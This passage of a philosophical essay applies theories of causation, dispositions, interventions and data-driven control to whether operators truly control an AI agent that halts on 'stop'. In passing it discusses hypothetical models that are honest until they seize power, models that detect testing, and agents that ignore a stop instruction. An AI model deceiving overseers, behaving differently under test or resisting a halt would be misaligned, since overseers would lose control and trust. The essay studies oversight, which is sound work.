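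No statement about one company's agent would be a law either. At most, "this agent halts after 'stop'" might follow from the laws together with facts about the agent. An operator could try to derive it from physics and the weights, but the derivation would have to trace the agent's internal mechanism. The alternative is a higher-level law. Some of Lewis's followers extend his account to laws outside physics, and one can imagine a law of machine learning that any model with a certain kind of training obeys short instructions within a certain range. The operator could then support the claim by describing how the developers trained the agent, without looking inside it. This would be a good defence of the conformity view, but nobody has a law of that kind precise enough for us to predict what the agent does halfway through a payment.

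### A timer that halts the agent

Suppose the message had no effect in any of the 3,000 tests. Operators were scheduled to send "stop" on the hour, and a timer installed to limit costs halted the agent at one second past the hour. The hour is the common cause of the message and the halt. A halt always followed the message, so on the simple theory "stop" caused the halt. The operators would have the same record as before but no control over the agent.

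Mill would say that the link between the message and the halt is not a law of nature. Neither is the link between the timer and the halt, which holds only because somebody installed the timer. Both regularities follow from the laws plus the way people arranged the tests. To tell whether the message or the timer causes the halt, a regularity theory needs more detail about how the conditions relate to each other.

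J. L. Mackie supplied some in 1965 and 1974. A house may burn down because of a short circuit, in the presence of oxygen and without a sprinkler, or because of an arsonist with petrol. The short circuit would not be enough on its own, but its group of conditions would not be enough without it. The group as a whole is enough for a fire, though not necessary, since the arsonist's group would also do. The short circuit is therefore an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an INUS condition for short. For an agent that does respond to its operator, the full regularity might look like this:

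halt ⇔ ("stop" and connection up and no payment under way) or budget spent or crash

The double arrow means that a halt occurs exactly when at least one of the groups is present. "Stop" is an INUS condition. This account is more realistic than Hume's constant conjunction because it allows for messages that don't produce a halt and for halts without a message.

Unfortunately, Mackie's theory gives the wrong answer about the timer. Assume these two regularities:

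message sent ⇔ (hour strikes and operator at desk) or operator has another reason

halt ⇔ (hour strikes and timer on) or crash

Suppose that someone sends the message, has no other reason for sending it, and the timer is on. The hour must have struck, or there would have been no message, so the agent halts. These three facts together are enough for a halt, but they would not be enough without the message, so the message is an INUS condition. Mackie knew of this problem from an example of Bertrand Russell's, in which London workers go home just after factory hooters sound in Manchester. He thought the hooters lacked "causal priority", roughly because nobody could keep the Londoners at work by silencing them, but he did not think he had managed to analyse this notion.

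Later regularity theorists deal with the problem by removing redundant groups, an approach that Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed in 2001 and Michael Baumgartner developed. If we add the three facts about the message to the list of groups that are enough for a halt, we can delete them without leaving any halt unexplained, because the striking hour and the timer already account for every halt they cover. We can't delete the hour and the timer instead, because the agent also halts on the hour when nobody is at the desk. We therefore remove the message and keep the timer.

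This gives the right answer about the world, but the operator cannot derive it from the record. An operator was at the desk in all 3,000 tests, so the record contains no halt without a message. Baumgartner also requires a cause to stay on the list when someone adds further factors, but an operator who has never heard of the timer will not think to add it. The operator can intervene by withholding the message when the hour strikes. Failing that, the operator must know enough about how people set up the system to suspect that there is a timer. Baumgartner's theory is also disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther argue in recent work that it either fails to reduce causation to something non-causal or cannot be applied to many standard examples.

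### Which messages count as alike

All these theories assume that we can sort events into types, but the same events can be sorted in different ways. The 3,000 messages were instances of the word "stop", but they were also, for example, messages sent during small tasks, and each description gives a different regularity to project onto new cases. The effect can also be described in more than one way. "The agent halts" and "the screen shows 'stopped'" may have described every test equally well, but the operator cares only about the first.

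Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the same observations can fit generalizations that make conflicting predictions. He defined an object as "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these generalizations disagree about the color of emeralds first examined after that date.

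We can do the same with halting. The agent "shalts" after a message if it halts before 2030 or carries on working from 2030 on. It has shalted all 3,000 times it was sent "stop". If we project this regularity, we should expect it to ignore the message in 2030.

Somebody who grew up with "shalts", and with a matching word for the opposite behaviour, would need to mention a date to define "halts", so we can't reject "shalts" just because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that we should project the terms that people have projected successfully in the past. Lewis held that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, but he treated naturalness as basic and did not analyse it further.

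Both answers are less reassuring for learned systems than for emeralds. A network sorts its inputs by whatever numerical patterns reduced the loss during training, and these need not match the terms that have served people well. "Wolf" is a natural term, but the classifier in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example sorted its pictures by snow. Snow differs from grue, though, because a photograph of a husky in the snow would have exposed the mistake at once. No test before 2030 can distinguish halting from shalting so directly. A tester has a practical reason to worry about snow and small tasks, but it isn't yet clear that anyone has one to worry about shalting.

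### Arvan's argument against safety testing

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks AI developers should worry a great deal that the same evidence can fit different learned functions. He summarises his argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), a Scientific American article, where he compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. All the evidence before that date fits both. No model took power that night, but the example works with any later date.

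Arvan generalises from this. Researchers can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the practically unlimited situations it could encounter. They cannot, for example, safely test how it behaves with real control of critical infrastructure. For every well-behaved function that fits their evidence, infinitely many badly behaved ones fit it too. He thinks the same argument applies to research on a model's internals, because that research also relies on observing a tiny subset of cases. If he is right, the mechanism view fails along with the conformity view. He concludes that nobody can reliably tell what a model has learned, and that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

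The last step is mistaken because infinitely many alternatives can share a small total probability. If the honest function has a probability of 0.9, the dishonest ones might have 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to only 0.1. To show that the dishonest functions are jointly more probable, Arvan would need to give a reason other than their number for expecting training to produce them.

The rest of the argument would rule out far too much. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with a similar argument and compares it with the theory that gravity will stop working next year. A commenter adds the example of a computer chip's division circuit. Nobody could test it on every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so the argument implies that nobody can ensure it divides correctly. Yet after a 1994 recall over a faulty divider cost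 Intel $475 million, the company turned to formal verification, mathematically proving that a design meets its specification, and it has avoided another major recall over such an error.

This is a good objection to Arvan, but it doesn't help the conformity view much. Intel's engineers could prove things about the divider because they had designed it and knew how it was supposed to work. The person who began the LessWrong discussion also has a fair reply about gravity: we may safely prefer simple hypotheses about nature, but a learning algorithm might produce something complicated that nobody intended. Whether training tends to produce simple functions is an empirical question, and we can't settle it with Goodman's riddle.

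A model also differs from an emerald in that its weights fix the probability of every output for every input. If the model has a fixed vocabulary and a limit on length, the number of possible inputs is finite, though enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10 to the power of 5,000 different prompts of 1,000 pieces each. If two functions differ on any of the possible inputs, the weights compute at most one of them. A network also has no internal clock, so it can behave differently in 2030 only if its input contains the date or some sign of it. A tester can therefore put a false date in the input and see what happens, which nobody can do with an emerald.

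Arvan could answer that a model may recognise a false date, and he says that models can tell when people are testing them. This is a serious worry, but it concerns how capable particular models are, so researchers can investigate it, and it no longer depends on there being infinitely many functions. Agents raise another problem because they keep notes and developers update their weights, so a result about one version may not apply to the next.

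His own proposal is to manage AI as societies manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This also relies on induction. If we can never infer from finite evidence what a model has learned, we can't infer that it will respond to deterrence either. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that test results alone can't distinguish between hypotheses that agree on all the tests. An operator needs another reason to project halting rather than shalting, such as knowledge of how training works, the results of inspection, or experience with similar systems.

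### Facts about cases that nobody tests

Suppose nobody ever sends "stop" while the agent is making a payment. Someone who claims to control the agent in that situation means that it would have halted if they had sent the message. A regularity theorist may not be able to say this, because the relevant regularity has no instances.

Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, turn this difficulty into an objection to every view on which laws merely summarise what happens. They imagine a world with three kinds of particle. Paper particles have always destroyed the rock particles they met, and scissor particles have always destroyed the paper particles they met, but rock and scissor have never met. A scientist called Lucy gets funding to bring them together, but the world ends just before she does. She seems to have missed a discovery. Yet if laws only summarise events, there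 was no law about rock and scissor for her to discover, because the two never met. The same would be true if she had given up science to sail around the world.

Supporters of such views, called Humeans, can reply that real physics is more unified than this, so the best summary of all the other particle interactions might already imply what rock and scissor would do. Dewar and Weatherall answer that the experiment would then be a waste of money, since the law is already settled and a theorist could work it out more cheaply with a pencil. This answer is less convincing for the agent. Chips have multiplied and added numbers countless times, and those regularities, together with the weights, the input and any random choices, fix what the agent would do during a payment, but nobody can work out the result with a pencil. Running the agent on a simulated payment is by far the easiest way to do the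 calculation, so a Humean operator still has a fact to discover and a reason to experiment.

Dewar and Weatherall object more generally that Humeans have no reason to expect regularities in one region of space and time to hold elsewhere. A run of 100 heads might suggest that a coin always lands heads, but not to someone who is sure that each toss is independent of the others. They think Humeans are in the same position about every regularity, because Humeans deny that anything makes regularities continue. The objection would undermine all predictions from test records, including those of the conformity view.

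*Humean Disillusion* (Ismael, 2023) reports the best Humean reply, which Barry Loewer and David Albert gave in conversation. They say that this is just the ordinary problem of induction. On their view, everyone must start by giving more probability to worlds in which the part we have seen resembles the whole. Humeans can stop there, but their opponents must also infer laws that lie behind the complete pattern of events. Ismael objects that Humeans regard every arrangement of events as possible, and that most arrangements are nothing like the part we have seen. She compares betting on resemblance anyway to assuming that her socks match the Queen's underwear because she can see only her socks.

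She is right that the bet looks arbitrary if nothing connects one part of the world with another. But governing laws wouldn't remove the operator's uncertainty, because a law under which the agent shalts would govern it just as strictly as a law under which it halts. Dewar and Weatherall themselves assume that the same regularities hold in every region because these regularities have held in the regions people have observed, which is another inference from a finite sample. Someone who believes in governing laws therefore has no more evidence about next year's messages than a Humean with the same records.

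They also assume that regularities would survive small local changes, such as Lucy's experiment or an operator's decision not to send a message. Claims of control depend on this assumption, and Humeans can make sense of much of it with Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, what would have happened without the message is what happens in possible worlds that match ours until shortly before it, depart from our laws as little as possible so that nobody sends it, and then follow those laws again. In the timer example, the timer still goes off on the hour in those worlds and the agent halts, so the message made no difference. But an operator who doesn't know about the timer can't reason this way, and has to withhold the message and see whether the agent still halts.

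## What interventions and mechanisms add to a regularity

An operator who suspects that a timer is halting the agent can test this by choosing moments unrelated to the clock, then sending "stop" at some of them and nothing at the others. Some philosophers also use experiments of this kind to explain what causation is. They start from the idea, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a means of changing E. This idea ties causation to control much more closely than regularity theories do, and is the natural basis for the intervention view.

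### The conditions on an intervention

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This handles simple cases of a common cause. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both, and nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. But if an experimenter freely decides to push the needle down whenever she notices that the pressure has dropped, the needle and the storms still go together. Similarly, if a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because the treatment encourages them, the doctor's free action helped them, but not through the drug.

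James Woodward's theory, interventionism, avoids these problems by asking about the causes and effects of the action instead of its freedom. Let X be whether the operator sends "stop" and Y whether the agent halts. The operator shuffles a pack of cards marked "send" and "don't send", and does whatever the next card says. The draw is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

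1. The draw is the only cause of whether the message goes out, so the striking hour no longer affects it.
2. The draw does not affect the agent by any route that bypasses the message. (The useless drug fails this condition.)
3. Nothing that causes the draw also affects the agent by a route that bypasses the message. (The experimenter who watches the weather fails this one.)
4. The draw leaves the other causes of halting as they were, apart from any that lie between the message and the halt.

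On a simple version of the theory, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, and it need not involve a person. A network fault that lost half the operator's messages at random would serve as an intervention as well as the cards do.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the difference between seeing and intervening. P(halt | message) is the probability of a halt when we observe a message, and P(halt | do(message)) is the probability of a halt if someone intervenes to send one. If the timer halts the agent and the message does nothing, P(halt | message) equals 1 across the operator's 3,000 records, but P(halt | do(message)) is no higher than the probability of a halt without a message.

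### Sending "stop" at random times

Suppose the operator plans 100 runs. A program picks a random moment in each run, and a shuffled pack with 50 cards of each kind decides whether the operator sends "stop" at that moment. The operator then records whether the agent halts within ten seconds. It halts in 50 of the 50 runs with a message and in 3 of the 50 without one. (These figures are invented.)

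If the message made no difference, the same 53 runs would have halted however the cards were shuffled, and all 50 "send" cards would have had to fall on those runs by chance. The probability of that is about 2 in 10 to the power of 25. So the message causes halting under the conditions of the test, raising its probability from roughly 6 per cent to near 100. The operator did not need to know about the timer to find this out, whereas someone applying Baumgartner's regularity theory would. The shuffled cards are unrelated to the timer and to any causes of halting that nobody has thought of, so these causes affect both groups alike, apart from chance differences.

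The test does not show what halted the agent in the original 3,000 runs. If the agent takes a few seconds to respond to a message, the timer would have halted it first every time. Geneticists face a similar problem when an inactive gene takes over from one they have switched off, so they hold the backup gene inactive and then vary the first. The operator could likewise switch off the timer and send "stop" on the hour.

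The second condition might also have a problem. If the operator opens a control panel only when a card says "send", opening the panel may interrupt the agent whatever the operator types. A better design would have the operator open it in every run and send a harmless word such as "noted" in the other 50. Also, 50 successes don't rule out occasional failures. An agent that ignores one message in thirty would still halt 50 times in a row about 18 per cent of the time.

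The cards also randomised only the message, so if all 100 tasks were small, the operator has learned nothing about large ones. Randomisation rules out rival explanations of the test results, but it doesn't show whether the same results would occur under other conditions.

### Invariance

Woodward (2000) calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Unlike being a law of nature, invariance comes in degrees, depending on how widely the generalisation holds. A generalisation can be invariant even if it has exceptions or holds only in a limited region and period. Invariance therefore suits the "stop" example much better than Hume's constant conjunction, which a single ignored message would break. The link between message and halt could be invariant under changes of language and task as long as the company uses the same weights.

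Hitchcock and Woodward hold that an explanation is deeper when its generalisation is invariant over a wider range. They distinguish this from generality across different objects. Finding that forty other agents also halt on "stop" would extend the operator's generalisation to more objects but add little depth, because depth depends on how this agent would behave if its own circumstances were different.

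An operating range effectively lists the changes under which a claim of control is supposed to hold, and some of those changes need to be specified carefully. Statisticians such as Donald Rubin and Paul Holland have objected to causal claims that leave unclear what changing the cause would involve. The claim "Stop works on large tasks" has this fault because one can enlarge a task by adding steps, letting it run overnight or putting more money at stake, and the agent might halt in one case but not another.

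The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that interventionism favors one way of testing causal claims over all others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that observation can also support a causal claim, as long as we take the claim to be about what an intervention would do. For example, an operator who won't risk experimenting during real payments can still learn something from records of payments in which the network happened to lose a message.

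### Whether the theory is circular

Interventionism explains causation in terms of interventions, but every condition on an intervention mentions causes or effects, so someone with no idea what a cause is could not learn it from this theory. The encyclopedia entry acknowledges this and adds that critics have understated how many causal notions the theory needs. Hume's followers hoped to explain causation in non-causal terms, but interventionists have given up on that.

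They have two replies to the charge that this makes their theory empty. First, the conditions concern how the cards relate to the message, the agent and the other causes of halting, not whether the message halts the agent. Second, the operator can check the cards without already knowing whether it does, as people must be able to do if they ever learn anything from experiments.

The other reply is that the theory conflicts with rival theories about particular cases, which an empty theory could not do. On one rival theory, a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process that transfers energy, momentum or something similar. Suppose the message "stop" works by cutting the agent off from a signal that keeps it running. No such process connects the message to the halt, so on this theory the message did not cause the halt. Interventionists say it did, because changing the message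 changes whether the agent halts, and theirs is the better answer for anyone who wants to stop an agent.

The circularity matters little to the operator, who does not need a definition in non-causal terms. A regress about knowledge is a bigger problem. To learn from the cards that "stop" halts the agent, the operator must know that the cards meet the four conditions. That is causal knowledge, and it presumably came from earlier experiments that also relied on causal knowledge.

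### Why doing teaches more than watching

In *Taking Control*, Henning Strandin (2020) tries to show how the regress could end. Strandin thinks Woodward's theory fails as a definition of causation but keeps its claim that X causes Y if Y changes under an intervention on X. To use this claim, people must be able to intervene without first proving that they have done so. Strandin argues that human beings are built in a way that often lets them do this.

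When someone pushes a button, the push moves it with a precise force and does little else, so the first two conditions usually hold. Strandin drops the requirement that the push be the only cause of the button's movement. The third condition is harder, since something might have caused both the push and whatever followed. But the skull shields the brain from most outside influences, and those that get in come mainly through the senses. If a nearby event made a person push the button, they would usually know. Distant common causes are also unlikely to explain a strong correlation, because unrelated influences dilute their effects at each step. If each step preserves half of the variation from the original cause, only about a thousandth is left after ten steps.

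People also feel their own actions. A passenger who sees a driver's hands and the steering wheel move together cannot tell which is moving the other, but the driver can tell from the direction of the force on her hands. Strandin adds a reliabilist theory of knowledge, on which the driver can know this without being able to justify it. People would then have some initial causal knowledge on which to base more careful experiments.

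Strandin holds that two people could observe the same external events and yet be in very different positions if one of them had produced the first event. Strandin is arguing against the view that an experiment merely lets us observe circumstances that seldom arise by themselves, so that it makes no difference whether we produce them or wait for them.

The account is speculative, as Strandin says. Psychologists have evidence that people sense their own agency separately from judging it, but Strandin knows of no research on how well this sense works when people don't yet know what their actions will do. A Humean could also say that what helps the driver is knowing where her action came from, which is one more regularity. Still, the argument explains what was wrong with the 3,000 tests. The operators tied their actions to the clock, and the argument applies only when people do not tie their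 actions to an outside event.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Suppose the operator now runs thousands of randomised tests under many conditions, and the agent always halts when told. These results don't establish that the agent has a standing disposition to halt, one that it has even when nobody is sending it messages. An example that C. B. Martin published in 1994 shows why.

*Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) explains why "current would flow if a conductor touched it" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wire to be live. Martin imagined a machine, the electro-fink, that is attached to a dead wire and makes it live the instant a conductor touches it. Everyone who tests the wire gets a shock, though the wire is dead whenever nobody is touching it, so the condition is not sufficient. The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead at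 a touch, so the condition is not necessary either.

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis points out that a real machine could work this way without reacting instantly. Many dispositions take time to have their effect, so the machine only needs to be quick. An ordinary circuit-breaker can let some current through and still cut it off before anyone is electrocuted. In another example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass he is fond of, ready to cast a spell that will make it unbreakable as soon as anything strikes it. The glass would survive every test, even though it is exactly like the other glasses from the same production line, which do break when struck.

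Now suppose the developer's test server runs a watchdog program. Whenever the operator sends a message, the watchdog inserts strict instructions about obedience before the agent reads it. Without them the agent would carry on working. The randomised test cannot expose this, because the message really does cause the halt, by way of the watchdog. The trouble starts when a customer installs the same agent without the watchdog. (A model that can tell when people are testing it raises a similar problem, but there the trigger is in the model.)

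The operator of the test server does control the agent while the watchdog is running, because control depends on what would happen if the operator sent the message, and the agent would halt. But the tests cannot justify attributing this disposition to the agent itself, or expecting the agent to keep it when somebody moves the agent elsewhere.

Lewis's solution was to look for a causal basis. A struck glass breaks because of both the blow and some property of the glass, such as how its molecules are bonded. The sorcerer's glass has this property too and would lose it only when struck, so it is fragile. If Lewis is right, a disposition depends on what is inside the thing, which favours the mechanism view. But the basis alone does not determine what will happen. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, reports that Alexander Bird and Sungho Choi found further counterexamples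 in which something masks a disposition or mimics it. An antidote, for example, can stop a poison from killing someone without changing the poison's chemical structure. Similarly, an agent might respond to "stop" as intended, but a separate program might then restart it.

We can also detect the sorcerer without studying glass, by striking another glass from the same production line. A developer can run the equivalent test more easily than a glassmaker, because a copy of a model's weights is exact. Running the copy on a machine without the usual supporting software would expose the watchdog. The developer would have to suspect that something about the test server matters, but would not need to know what.

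### What a mechanism is supposed to add

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave the standard account of mechanistic explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). In their account, a mechanism's parts and activities form a series of stages that leads regularly from starting to finishing conditions, and an explanation has to show how each stage produces the next. When one nerve cell excites another, for instance, an electrical signal reaches the end of the first cell, calcium flows in, and small sacs release a chemical that crosses a gap and binds to receptors on the second.

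This kind of explanation can help the operator predict failures. Suppose engineers discover that the agent checks for messages only between one use of a tool and the next. In tests, every tool finished within five seconds, so the agent always seemed to respond promptly. Without further tests, the engineers can now predict that if "stop" arrives at the start of a forty-minute file transfer, the agent will carry on for forty minutes. They can also predict that a long task won't delay the halt as long as each tool is quick. But this mechanism is in the ordinary software around the network, so the engineers can use it to predict when the network will receive the message, but not what the network will do with it.

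Daniel Steel examined this sort of reasoning in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. Toxicologists cannot feed people a suspected carcinogen, so they feed it to animals. Steel points out that this can be circular. To know that rats are a good guide to humans, researchers must know that the poison works the same way in both, but if they knew that much about humans, they would not need the rats. His solution is to compare the mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a mould toxin, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, whose livers are much better at neutralising one of its products. Researchers can compare how human livers handle that product with how rat and mouse livers do, without giving anyone cancer.

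The operator could do the same with large tasks. One stage where they probably differ from small ones is the text given to the model. After ten hours of work, there may be so much text that the surrounding software starts leaving parts out, perhaps including the message. An engineer can check this without waiting for an emergency. But the method only works for someone who knows the stages and has a good idea of where differences are likely. Toxicologists have that knowledge about the liver, but hardly anyone has it about large networks, where the mechanism view could help most.

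### Whether mechanisms need counterfactuals

Stathis Psillos argued in 2004 that mechanisms are less fundamental than counterfactuals. To describe a mechanism, we have to say that one part acts on the next, not just that it comes before it. Psillos thinks we can make sense of this only through counterfactuals about what would have happened to the second part if the first had been different. But counterfactuals don't always need mechanisms, because if some physical interactions are fundamental, no further mechanism lies behind them, and it can still be true that changing one thing would have changed another.

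We can see the force of this in a case where two possible mechanisms fit the same records. Let X be how urgent the operator's instruction is, Y the priority for stopping that the agent writes in its plan, and Z how many seconds sooner it halts. U and V stand for other influences. Suppose that

Y = 2X + U

Z = X + 3Y + V

Here the written plan is part of the mechanism. If we substitute the first equation into the second, we get Z = 7X + 3U + V. The same records therefore also fit the following pair, where W stands for 3U + V:

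Y = 2X + U

Z = 7X + W

In this version the plan is a by-product and has no effect on the halt. Observing X, Y and Z cannot distinguish the two versions. Raising the priority by one point, with nothing else altered, would make the agent halt three seconds sooner in the first version but would change nothing in the second. To say that the plan is part of the mechanism is therefore to make a claim about what would happen if someone intervened on it.

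Machamer and his co-authors would object that activities such as binding and pushing are productive in themselves, and that these activities make counterfactuals true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a drug would help patients who received it through an intervention, there is very probably a biochemical explanation, but whether anyone could state that explanation without further counterfactuals is an open question.

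The evidence has to include interventions, whoever is right about the metaphysics. Researchers who have only seen one feature of a network become active after another need to change the earlier feature and see what happens to the later one. Mechanistic evidence is therefore the same kind of evidence the operator got with the cards, gathered at more places in the network.

### Anaesthetics and the CAST trial

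Doctors have long controlled systems that nobody designed. In October 1846 William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it, though nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil are stronger, which led most researchers to believe for decades that the drugs act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most researchers now think the drugs act mainly on proteins, but it is still unclear how this makes a person unconscious.

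Anaesthetists surely had control during all this time. When they raise or lower the dose, the patient sinks deeper or begins to wake, and when they stop giving the drug, the patient comes round. This evidence comes from interventions, not just from a good record, and it counts strongly against any version of the mechanism view on which control requires knowing how the system works inside.

However, a few people inherit a condition called malignant hyperthermia, in which some common anaesthetics make the muscles overheat, often fatally without treatment. Doctors had anaesthetised other patients successfully for more than a century before they recognised the condition around 1960, after several members of one Australian family had died under anaesthesia. Researchers later traced most cases to a faulty channel that releases too much calcium inside muscle cells. Doctors can now test relatives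 for the fault before an operation, and they understand why a drug that reduces the release of calcium helps. Anaesthetists had control over anaesthesia in most patients before they knew this mechanism, but knowing it helped them identify the patients in whom that control would fail.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows the danger of relying on an incompletely understood mechanism. People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death.

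The investigators recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to receive the drug or a placebo. With encainide, 432 patients received the drug and 425 its placebo. With flecainide, the numbers were 323 and 318. The investigators stopped both parts of the trial early. After an average of ten months, the deaths were as follows:

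| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 per cent of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.5 per cent of those on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference highly significant. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting or needing a pacemaker, were equally common in both groups, so a doctor who looked only for those would have had no warning of the higher death rate.

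This result is awkward for the conformity view because the drugs did what doctors chose them to do, and the investigators had checked this in every patient. Doctors controlled the extra beats and mistook that for control over survival. An operator who trusts a screen that shows "stopped" makes the same mistake.

This case also counts against the mechanism view. The rationale for the treatment was mechanistic. The drug would suppress extra beats, and fewer extra beats would mean fewer fatal arrhythmias. The first step was correct, but the second rested on a correlation, and it sounded plausible enough that many doctors prescribed the drugs before anyone had tested that step. A defender can rightly say that the doctors did not understand enough of the mechanism, but before the trial they had no way of knowing how much was enough.

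Woodward's second condition explains why the trial did not show that extra beats are harmless. Testing whether suppressing them saves lives requires an intervention that affects survival only by suppressing them. The drugs were not such an intervention, because they seem to have harmed the heart in some other way, which the 1991 results did not identify. *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 1995) investigated whether the drugs are dangerous when part of the heart is short of blood. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites some evidence that they are. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with one type of heart attack but by only 1.7 in those with another, which suggests that the danger comes from a poor blood supply rather than from old scars. Such subgroup comparisons are weaker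 evidence than the trial as a whole, because they split only 89 deaths into smaller groups.

The explanation matters because doctors have had to decide which other patients the CAST result applies to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes them for extending it, without direct evidence, from people who had recently had heart attacks to people with quite different heart diseases. If a poor blood supply made the drug harmful, some of those patients may have gone without a useful treatment. This is Steel's kind of argument, and it gives researchers a good reason to run a trial in those patients. After CAST, few doctors would want to prescribe the drug on this argument alone.

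### Information and motives as means of control

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we usually influence people more effectively by giving them information and motivations than by trying to alter their brain activity. Giving a colleague reasons, for example, is a better way to get her to vote for a proposal than acting on her brain. An anaesthetist, however, does act on the physical parts of the brain.

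List explains this in terms of difference-making. My intention to vote "yes" makes a difference to whether I raise my arm if two conditions hold: without the intention I would not raise it, and with the intention I would also raise it in similar circumstances. An exact state of my neurons fails the first condition, because if a few of them had fired slightly differently, I would still have had the intention and raised my arm. List uses the term "control variable", borrowed from other philosophers, for a quantity that systematically changes an outcome when someone changes it. List thinks the control variables for human actions are psychological states, even though every such state depends on the brain.

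List applies the same test to AI systems. If we can explain a system's actions best by citing its goals and its representations of the world, the control variables are at that level rather than in the underlying algorithm. An operator would then control the system better by sending it a message than by changing individual weights, just as asking a colleague to do something works better than stimulating their brain with an electrode. List does not claim to have shown that any current system is like this. The operator has found a good control variable if the link between what the agent represents the operator as wanting and whether the agent halts is invariant, holding in any language and at any stage of a task. If the agent responds only to the four letters of "stop", citing its goals adds nothing.

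The comparison with people also has limits. Reasons cannot replace anesthesia for a patient in surgery, and a colleague can understand a request perfectly but refuse it because they have no motive to comply. An operator who relies on messages therefore needs the agent to have, or at least act as if it had, a lasting motive to comply. If anything gave the agent that motive, it was training.

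## What mathematics says about controlling and testing a black box

An operator who sends messages to an agent and watches what it does is treating the agent as a black box, a system studied only through its inputs and outputs. Engineers were controlling black boxes long before language models existed, and mathematicians have worked out when such control is possible and how much testing it takes. Some of their theorems are surprisingly favourable to the conformity view. But these theorems depend on assumptions that a finite record of inputs and outputs cannot establish, for example that the box is linear or has few states.

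### Controlling a system from recorded data

Suppose a system's state is a single number, such as how much warmer a tank of water is than the room. At each step the operator can add heat (a positive input) or remove it (a negative one). The operator has two records:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.14 |

The tank is now at 1.14, and the operator wants it at 0 after one more step. If the system is linear, the operator can multiply a record by any number, or add two records together, and the result will be another thing the system could do. So the operator takes 2.5992 times the first record and subtracts 1.824 times the second:

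state: 2.5992 × 1 − 1.824 × 0.8 = 1.14

input: 2.5992 × 0 − 1.824 × 1 = −1.824

next state: 2.5992 × 0.8 − 1.824 × 1.14 = 0

An input of −1.824 will therefore take the tank from 1.14 to exactly 0. The operator has not written an equation for the tank and doesn't need to know that the box contains water.

In *A note on persistency of excitation*, Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005) proved a general version of this, which engineers now call the fundamental lemma. If the inputs in one recording are varied enough, anything the system could do over L steps is a weighted sum of L-step stretches of that recording. The system must be linear, its laws must not change over time, and it must be controllable, meaning that someone can steer it from any past onto any of its possible futures. If n variables describe the system's state, the inputs are varied enough when no single linear equation holds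 for every run of L + n consecutive inputs in the recording. The operator therefore needs to know n, or at least an upper limit on it.

*Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (van Waarde, De Persis and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the minimum number of input values, which is three for the tank, where L and n are both 1. Two records happened to be enough above because their state-input pairs, (1, 0) and (0.8, 1), are not multiples of each other, so mixtures of them give every possible pair. The lemma lets an operator guarantee this in advance by choosing the inputs well. This takes surprisingly little data. With one input variable and 1,000 state variables, the minimum for predicting a single step is 2,001 input values. The paper also shows that several short recordings can replace a long one, which helps if an unstable system would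 go out of bounds in a long experiment.

But a large amount of data is no use if the inputs never vary. The two records imply this law:

next state = 0.8 × state + 0.5 × input

If the operator holds the input at 1, the tank settles at 2.5, and every later record is "2.5, 1, 2.5". Three thousand copies of that record are also consistent with a system in which the input has no effect. The 3,000 "stop" messages have the same problem. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (Yu, Talebi and colleagues, 2021) proved that weaker conditions than those of Willems and colleagues are sometimes enough, but no theorem makes it possible to determine an input's effect from identical records.

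### When the system is not linear

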